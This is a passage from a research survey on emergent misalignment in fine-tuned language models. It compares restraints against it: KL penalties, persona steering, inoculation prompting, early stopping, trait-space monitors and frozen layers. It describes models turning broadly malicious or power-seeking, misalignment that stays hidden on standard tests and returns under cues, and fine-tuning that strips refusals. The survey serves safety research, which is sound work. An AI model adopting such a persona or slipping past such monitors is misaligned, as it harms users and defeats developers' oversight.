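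To look for the persona, Drake and Eberstadt averaged the model's internal signals over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers to get a direction. They then added this direction to the signals of models that had never trained on insecure code. On average, this made 2.8% of the answers misaligned, compared with 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the persona direction influences behavior, though nearly half of the medical misalignment remained after its removal.

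The claim that LoRA makes particular use of this direction has weaker support. LoRA's weight changes on insecure code lined up with the direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on insecure code. With a persona direction built without any of the fine-tuned models, the pattern vanished, and every ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5.

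They also measured whether the persona is a shortcut. Pushing the original chat model toward the persona lowered its loss on both insecure code (slope −0.52) and secure code (slope −0.37). Training on secure code produced almost no misalignment, so a shortcut of that size evidently doesn't have to lead to misalignment. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was close to zero, which fits the idea that the persona was no longer useful to the fully trained model.

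Eight checkpoints from a full fine-tuning run show no sign that the training first strengthens the persona and later replaces it with the coding habit. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at these checkpoints, even at step 11 of 750, when most answers were still prose.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the medical advice data lie closer to general misalignment, so any method of fitting the data produces it. They concede that their direct measure of this closeness barely separates medical advice from code. A better indicator was how strongly the persona still affected the training loss after full fine-tuning. It ranked the datasets in the same order as their misalignment, but there were only four datasets, and a developer could compute it only after training the model.

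### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a related explanation. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) reports that Soligo et al. found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment confined to one subject, and that the general solution is more stable. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both the bad advice and not to give it on other subjects.

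This would make a limit on weight change counterproductive. Suppose the general solution lies at a distance of 1 from the reference model and the narrow one at a distance of 2. An L2-SP penalty of (a/2) times the squared distance, with a = 0.1, is 0.05 for the general solution and 0.20 for the narrow one. Training then favors the general solution unless the narrow one's loss on the training data is lower by at least 0.15.

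The finding is a little hard to reconcile with the persona account. If general misalignment is easier to learn, full fine-tuning could learn it too, since being able to change more weights doesn't remove the easier solution. The experiments do not conflict. Soligo and colleagues and Drake and Eberstadt all found broad misalignment after full fine-tuning on openly harmful text. Only the insecure code gave a different result, and neither account predicts which datasets will behave like it. Insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o, and it isn't public whether OpenAI's fine-tuning changed all of that model's weights.

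Drake and Eberstadt tested the effect of how far the weights move by adding an L2-SP penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. The penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values, so it should bring the persona back if full fine-tuning avoided it only because the weights could move far.

| Penalty strength | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
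| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

They conclude that the structure of an update matters and its size does not. The result is some evidence against size, because misalignment stayed far below the 10.4% of the rank-1 adapter. But the two strongest penalties prevented the model from learning to write insecure code at all, so there was nothing to generalize. Only the weakest penalty tests the idea, and even it prevented most of that learning. The small rise in misalignment, from one answer in 800 to nine, may just reflect the larger number of coherent answers. There was no secure-code control.

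The test also can't show whether L2-SP would reduce misalignment where it does occur. That would require applying the penalty when training on bad medical advice or when training an adapter.

### Adding explicit restraints to an adapter

Kaczér and colleagues asked which restraints a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. All their supervised runs used rank-32 LoRA, so their experiments measure the effect of adding an explicit restraint to adapter training. They trained Qwen chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, one dataset at a time.

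They compared several restraints:

- **KL penalty.** They applied this to the fine-tuning examples.
- **Feature-distance penalty.** This penalizes the squared distance between the two models' internal signals at every fifth layer.
- **Persona steering.** This adds an "evil" direction to the model's signals during training and removes it afterward. Since the direction already supplies the harmful tendency, the weights have less reason to learn it.
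- **Inoculation prompting.** This works in a similar way through words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- **Mixed-in data.** This adds 5% more examples, taken from good answers to harmless requests.

They tried mixing in either random examples or a selected set. For the selected set, they computed the loss of each good answer under the original model and under several deliberately misaligned ones. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and an average of 1.5 under the misaligned models gets a score of about 0.5. They trained on the answers with the highest scores. They discarded refusals, which otherwise dominated the selection and made the model's answers less coherent.

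The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Narrow" is the share of harmful answers to questions on the subject of the training data. A good restraint should leave this share high, because the harmful training task stands in for any unusual task a customer might want to teach the model.

| Restraint | Broad, 7B | Narrow, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Broad, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
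| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| Random good answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 5.2% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 4.5% |

A KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment that LoRA alone allowed, so a rank-32 adapter is not a substitute for the penalty against this kind of damage. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are far larger than those between most methods compared in earlier sections.

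The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect on either kind of misalignment, even at a hundred times its original strength. It was probably still too weak, because a penalty that kept the model's internal activations from changing much should at least have slowed learning of the narrow task.

The success of the KL penalty is a little surprising, since it compares the models only on the fine-tuning examples and the broad misalignment appears outside them. One explanation is that the penalty stops the model from learning the harmful behavior. Varying the penalty's strength in the 7-billion-parameter model shows that this accounts for only part of its success.

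| Penalty strength | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

At a strength of 0.03, the penalty removed most of the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code without impairing the narrow behavior the model was trained on. With medical advice, it removed only about half before it began to impair the narrow behavior. One plausible explanation is that the persona also changes the probabilities of tokens in the training answers that are unrelated to the security flaw, so the penalty discourages the model from adopting the persona as a shortcut. This would help most where the persona fits the data poorly.

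### What the restraints cost

Harmless tasks show more directly how the KL penalty can impede learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On one version, ordinary LoRA training reached 30% accuracy, while accuracy with the KL penalty stayed at zero. This is an extreme case because the task rewards answers that are wrong under the standard meanings the reference model learned. On questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, the penalty did no harm and accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%.

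Persona steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% on grade-school mathematics without steering, but fell to 38% with the steering strength used in the main experiments. Mixing in ordinary good answers did no harm in this setting. Steering strongly toward an evil persona presumably spoils the responses the model learns from.

The direction of steering also matters. Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. After they removed the steering, misalignment had risen from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over three seeds each. The weights had apparently learned to counteract the steering. Steering in random directions at the same strength did not raise misalignment.

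On insecure code, by contrast, deleting the persona direction throughout LoRA training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Presenting the insecure code as a requested security exercise cut misalignment to zero in all three seeds tested. The "evil assistant" prompt used by Kaczér and colleagues was much less effective, reducing misalignment only from 4.0% to 1.9% in the smaller model and from 4.2% to 1.6% in the larger one. The wording of such a prompt may matter as much as the method.

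The KL penalty has a harder problem when the harmful signal runs through the whole dataset. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They told a Qwen model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers with rank-8 LoRA, then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The table shows how often it did so and how accurately it learned the number task.

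| Restraint | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Limit on the malicious trait | 6.5% | 99.9% |

No setting of the KL penalty removed the trait without hurting task performance. Cutting misalignment to 3.6% lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The last row shows a method that Liu and colleagues propose. Every five training steps, it estimates how far the model has moved toward the malicious trait, using the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, and it adds a penalty only when the movement leaves a narrow band around the starting value. It reached a similar level of safety with no measurable loss in task performance.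 However, a developer has to know which trait to look for, which a KL penalty doesn't require. The exact ranking is uncertain because the results average three seeds with only 160 test answers each, and the new method's standard deviation across seeds was 5.3 points.

### Blocking selected features

A similar trade-off appears when the restraint acts on particular features inside the model. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after LoRA training on bad financial advice to find the features that changed most. They kept 20 for which strengthening the change in the original model caused misalignment and reversing it in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment.

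A new fine-tuning run then adds a penalty on those features. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the reference model. If z₀ is 2, raising z to 3 adds a penalty of 1, and lowering it to 1 adds nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed. Everything else in the model can change freely.

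When the model was trained for a single pass through the financial advice, a strong penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers became incoherent. The penalty acts at layer 20 of 32. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers above that layer, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of training data, a moderate penalty removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced learning of the narrow task by about 4%. This was a better trade-off than they got with a KL penalty, persona steering or inoculation prompting. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not help.

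When training continued for more passes with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that freezing the layers above the penalty did not prevent this, so the model wasn't relying on changes in those layers. Replacing the fine-tuned model's signals at layer 20 with the original model's while it wrote its answers did remove the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, in features the penalty didn't cover. A second search found such features, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower in later runs.

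This resembles Springer and colleagues' theoretical warning that a defense built on directions identified at the start may fail as training proceeds. It also means that a result from one pass through the data is weak evidence of what happens over several passes.

A KL penalty covers all of the model's outputs on the training examples, so it leaves fewer such gaps, but its effect can also be temporary. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that after a KL penalty had kept misalignment narrow, a little more training without the penalty made it general. A customer who can keep fine-tuning a model after the provider has trained it with the penalty could therefore undo the protection without adding new harmful data.

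## Checkpoint studies of early stopping

If a little extra training can undo a KL penalty's protection, the length of a run matters even when a developer uses other restraints. Stopping early also takes fewer resources than most other restraints, because it needs neither a second model nor extra data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it can avoid most emergent misalignment. In their account, a model first learns the narrow task and becomes broadly misaligned only if training continues.

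Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues. The open models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families and had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each with rank-32 LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples. They used two random seeds and trained matching models on secure code for comparison.

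The test for misalignment has 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power seeking and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. One sentence begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, whereas after training on insecure code it wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

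A model counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of its counterpart trained on secure code. GPT-4o met this criterion, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met it with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 step by step

With the first seed, the fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points below its secure-code counterpart. To find a stopping point, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backward from the last checkpoint until the difference was no longer significant, which happened at step 8. (They say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, although nearly all the stopping points they report are multiples of four.) By step 8, the model had seen 1,024 examples, or 19% of the data. The gap stayed near zero until that step and widened sharply afterward.

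They measured how much of the task the model had learned by then as

(C₀ − C) / (C₀ − C_final),

where C is the security score of the code that the model writes, C₀ is the score before training and C_final is the score at the end. If the score started at 8, ended at 2 and stood at 2.4 at step 8, the model would have learned 5.6/6, or 93.3%, of the task. Those scores are invented, but 93.3% is the reported result. With the second seed, the model had learned the whole task by step 8.

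Schreiber and Goldstein then told the models, in a system prompt, to be evil. The early-stopped model gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code model. They call 45% and 36% comparable, but with 240 completions per condition, the gap is on the border of statistical significance. When the system prompt mentioned code, the secure-code model gave misaligned completions more often (60% to 64%) than the early-stopped one (36% to 45%). Much of the early-stopped model's remaining weakness therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

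Even without a system prompt, 22% of the secure-code model's completions were misaligned. A "safe" checkpoint is one that behaves about as well as this model, which may behave worse than the original model.

### Choosing the stopping point

The table lists the seven runs that ended in misalignment, each about 40 steps long, from the earliest stopping point to the latest.

| Last safe step | Task learned by then | Model | Seed |
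|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | First |
| 8 | 100.0% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B | Second |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B | First |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | Second |
| 32 | 100.0% | Qwen3-30B-Base | Second |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second |

On average, the last safe checkpoint kept 93% of the task, and in five of the seven runs it kept at least 90%. This is good evidence that a usable stopping point often exists when the training data is insecure code, but finding it in advance is much harder. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their seed, and the stopping point that worked for the first came twelve steps too late for the second. Stopping every model at step 8 would not work, because Llama-3.1-70B, with its other seed, had learned none of the task by step 12.

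Schreiber and Goldstein found each stopping point by testing for the misalignment they wanted to avoid. A developer could do the same, but would need both a test that covers the right behavior and a harmless counterpart to the training data, which few real datasets have.

How long a run stays safe can depend on the test. On the 240 sentences, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was safe until step 36. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the same run was safe only until step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. Truthfulness fell in 13 runs. In 11 of them, stopping early avoided the fall and kept an average of 99% of the task learning. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

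"Safe" also means only that a difference was not statistically significant. With its first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points below its twin and still passed because its scores were noisy (p = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller gap of 1.02 points. Searching backward for the first checkpoint that passes makes it more likely that a misaligned one will be accepted. If three checkpoints in a row are misaligned and the test independently catches each with a probability of 80%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would reduce this risk.

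The adversarial prompts came closest to such a retest, and Qwen3-235B did badly on them. When told in the system prompt to behave in a malicious, evil or insecure way, the early-stopped model gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code model. Stopping early had mostly hidden the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for mixing in good data, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting. These methods often eliminated misalignment on standard tests, but it returned when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training data.

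None of this shows whether stopping early preserves refusals. GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code, so early stopping had almost no loss to prevent. Earlier studies of refusals found conflicting effects from longer training. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Qi and colleagues found slightly less harmfulness after five passes through the data than after one, while Lyu and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose with more passes.

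### Medical advice

Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the sentence test. In 11 of them, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its eventual fall. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. No model remained safe through 90% of the fall in loss.

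Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the test. Training on reckless medical advice teaches a model to disregard people's safety, and some of the test sentences are about that disregard. Part of the measured misalignment may therefore be the trained behavior.

Truthfulness is further from the medical task, and it fell in only seven models. In four of them, stopping early avoided the fall while keeping at least 90% of the reduction in loss. The paper reports four of six (67%) because it leaves out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which again had no safe checkpoint.

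### A lower learning rate instead of stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tried to create some by training on one slice of the data at a time, but small slices had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the transition. They then cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might work better.

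The ridge equivalence described earlier suggests why a lower learning rate can replace early stopping. Early in a run, the distance the weights move depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, so training at 3% of the default rate resembles stopping after 3% of the steps. GPT-4o still learned nearly the whole task at the lower rate, which suggests that the default rate was far higher than the task required.

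Changing the learning rate during fine-tuning on harmful advice seems to offer no better trade-off between training loss and alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest advantage they found was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it were mostly noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

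A lower learning rate can even increase misalignment. Among Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 adapters, the one trained at the lowest rate was the most misaligned. Their results suggest that partly trained adapters are the most dangerous. If so, training less could leave a model near peak misalignment, which is a reason to test a reduced rate before relying on it.

### Why "early" has no common unit

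Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently. Both pairs used rank-32 LoRA and one pass through insecure code, but Drake and Eberstadt took 750 steps of 8 examples each, while Schreiber and Goldstein took 43 steps of up to 128 examples.

Step 8 of the DeepSeek run therefore has no clear counterpart in the 32-billion-parameter run. It corresponds to step 128 if we count examples seen, but to step 8, after only 64 examples, if we count weight updates. With an optimizer such as AdamW, the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the batch size, so 750 steps can move the weights much further than 43 steps at the same rate. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose a different learning rate for each model.

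The adapters may differ as well. Drake and Eberstadt used a rank-stabilized version of LoRA, which multiplies the update by α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 64 and r = 32, the multiplier is 11.3 instead of 2. Schreiber and Goldstein report the same α and rank but describe ordinary LoRA.

Their test might also miss misalignment as rare as the 3.4% that Drake and Eberstadt found using eight questions. If a secure-code model already gives misaligned completions 22% of the time, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did, an increase to 25.4% would not be statistically significant with 720 completions from each model (p ≈ 0.13). The same increase would be easy to detect in a model with a lower baseline rate.

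Training loss is not a reliable unit either, since Drake and Eberstadt's models could differ greatly in misalignment at almost the same loss. Even within Schreiber and Goldstein's paper, the figures are not directly comparable, because the 93% for code measures the skill learned and the 38.6% for medicine measures the fall in loss.

These differences may partly explain a disagreement about whether early stopping can work. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 training steps, with five seeds. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. Their coding behavior had diverged earlier but was still improving at that point, and Betley and colleagues doubt that simple early stopping would be enough.

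Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same order of events, but most of their models had nearly finished learning the task when misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, the probability of single words, such as "hitman" instead of "therapist" in advice about an unsatisfactory husband. This could detect the start of misalignment sooner than scores for whole completions.

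Overtraining alone does not explain emergent misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning run, the share of insecure code reached 13.9% by step 67 and was about 11% at step 750, when the model was still not broadly misaligned. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the probability of misaligned answers leveled off when training continued beyond one pass through the data.

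### The disagreement over model size

Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Betley and colleagues also find more misalignment in larger and more capable models. About 50% of answers from GPT-4.1 and 20% from GPT-4o were misaligned, and they report almost none from GPT-4o-mini in the supplement.

Researchers disagree about how large a model must be for fine-tuning on insecure code to misalign it. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found 16 of 400 answers misaligned, compared with none for the secure-code model.

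The 200-billion threshold is fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein tested no model between 30 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B was clearly misaligned with one seed and narrowly missed the cutoff with the other (p = 0.051 against a limit of 0.05). If both seeds had met the cutoff, the threshold would have been 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for the correlation. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so they use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. They also count all the parameters of models that use only some of them for each token.

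The medical data misaligned every model tested, down to 4 billion parameters, so using a small model does not prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also cite earlier work in which misalignment grew with model size in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma.

### Signals for when to stop

Measuring how the weights change during fine-tuning could replace running a behavioral test at every checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method from Fierro and Roger (2025), who compare the direction of the weight change with a direction associated with misalignment. A rising cosine similarity between the two is a warning sign that training is moving the model in the misaligned direction. The evidence so far covers only 7-billion-parameter models.

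Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read a signal from the model's internal activity. Before training, they find a direction dₜ for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power seeking, by contrasting system prompts that encourage the trait with prompts that discourage it. Every 10 steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and compute

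Δsₜ = (h − h₀) · dₜ,

where h is the average activity at one layer and h₀ is its value before training. A separate statistical model, fitted to earlier runs, converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misalignment.

The test used LoRA runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on datasets that were not used to fit the statistical model. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

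| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |

The poor results for loss and total weight change are further evidence that a developer cannot choose a stopping point based on how far training has gone. The direction of the change also matters. Two Llama checkpoints had drifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

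The seven-trait signal detects misalignment well but rarely predicts it. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning before the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. A developer would therefore usually have to return to an earlier checkpoint. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a persona feature became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, while misalignment scores were still zero. This gives some hope of an earlier warning, but the experiment varied the share of incorrect data, not the length of training.

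The signal also needs recalibration when the training setup changes. On fully fine-tuned models, the version calibrated on LoRA missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, partly because the internal drift leveled off within 10 steps instead of about 60. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it using runs of that model, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix this. Calibration requires examples of dangerous training. When Nghiem and colleagues removed nearly all of these from the calibration data, the signal missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

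## Tests of frozen layers and protected directions

Stopping a run at the right moment requires a reliable safety test at every checkpoint. If a developer knew which parts of a model produce its refusals, they could instead freeze those parts and let the run finish. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines four methods for finding such parts, which together pick out individual weights, neurons, whole layers and parts of a LoRA update. Other methods protect directions, which are patterns of change that can involve every weight in a matrix.

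### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these are layers 6 to 12 of 32. The paper proposes SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), which is full fine-tuning with such layers frozen.

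Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that SPPFT largely preserved refusals where full fine-tuning destroyed them. They say the original tests used ordinary instruction data, or data that plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). Such results don't show whether freezing any other seven layers would work as well, or how many openly harmful examples the method can withstand.

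### Freezing the bottom layers

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, froze layers for a different reason. They suspected that a fine-tuned model often keeps an old ability but stops using it. To test this on refusals, they repeated an experiment by Qi and colleagues that trains Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. After ten passes through the examples, the model's safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model restored the score to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so most of the ability had probably survived.

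Zheng and colleagues then repeated the identity training with the token embedding table and the bottom layers frozen. With nothing frozen, 99.8% of harmful requests succeeded. Freezing three layers lowered this to 79.6%, and freezing six lowered it to 1.15%.

Their theory doesn't explain such a sharp change. It treats the model as a stack of L linear layers, each of which adds its output to its input. If training changes each layer's weights by at most ε, the final output shifts by at most

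Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) × (size of the input),

where δ limits the size of each layer's original weights. Every layer that can change adds the same amount to this bound. Freezing three of 32 layers therefore lowers it by about 9%, and freezing six lowers it by about 19%. The jailbreak rate alone also can't show whether the model with six frozen layers had learned its new identity at all. If it hadn't, its refusals survived because the training failed.

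Freezing layers hurt performance when the training data contained new facts. In a test of knowledge editing, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. But in a sequence of instruction tasks that needed little new knowledge, freezing raised the average score from 47.4 to 51.9. Zheng and colleagues also compared freezing with replaying old data, using a small model that learned facts about invented people. Freezing raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to at most 44%, while mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. They say they don't offer freezing as a defense against jailbreak attacks.

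### Accidental contamination

A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data may receive a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing helps here, using six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They first trained a LoRA adapter on harmful requests with compliant answers, which removed each model's refusals. To find where the damage took effect, they ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text and replaced the damaged model's internal signals at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, most refusals came back when they did this at layer 15 or later. They then froze every layer up to about that depth (layers 0 to 17 in Llama) and repeated the training from the original model.

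As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. Both versions had the same number of trainable layers, so any difference between them must come from the position of the frozen layers.

In the contamination test, Llama was trained on 100 examples, mostly ordinary instructions with some harmful ones mixed in. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests afterward, as a range over three seeds. The original model refused 92% to 96% of these requests.

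| Harmful share of the data | No freeze | Bottom 18 layers frozen | Top 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, freezing the bottom layers preserved most refusals, and the control shows that the layers' position mattered. The model still achieved nearly 90% of the loss improvement on its task that it did without freezing. At 15%, most of the protection was gone.

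Every mixture had 100 examples, so the experiment can't show whether the limit depends on the proportion or the number of harmful examples. When the data contained only harmful examples, the freeze on Llama still worked with ten but had failed by 25, which suggests that the number matters. A dataset of 20,000 examples with 0.5% harmful content contains 100 harmful examples. The harmless examples might dilute their effect, but a developer can't assume that 5% is a safe level of contamination in a large dataset.

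The limit also varies between models. The next table shows refusal rates after training only on small numbers of harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Located layers frozen | Equally many frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
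| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Yi, freezing either end of the model preserved most refusals, so freezing the located layers had no clear advantage. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, kept refusing after fine-tuning on five or ten harmful examples, even with no layers frozen.

### Safer answers without refusals

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, none of the six models refused more than 3% of harmful requests, even with the located layers frozen. But the safety judge Llama Guard 3 rated the frozen models' answers as less harmful.

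| Model | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, equally many frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The two measures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it was fluent and had a standard phrase near the beginning, such as an apology or a statement that the model can't help. Of 1,800 responses from the frozen models, 535 had no such phrase but still counted as safe, compared with 131 without a freeze. Two-thirds of the 535 contained a legal or ethical warning. Typically, the model repeated the request and then commented on it.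 For example, when asked to teach people cyberbullying, Llama repeated the topic as a question and recommended being respectful.

Freezing therefore prevented some harm even after the refusals disappeared. The benefit was small in Llama and largest in OLMo-2-13B, but most models still gave unsafe answers most of the time.

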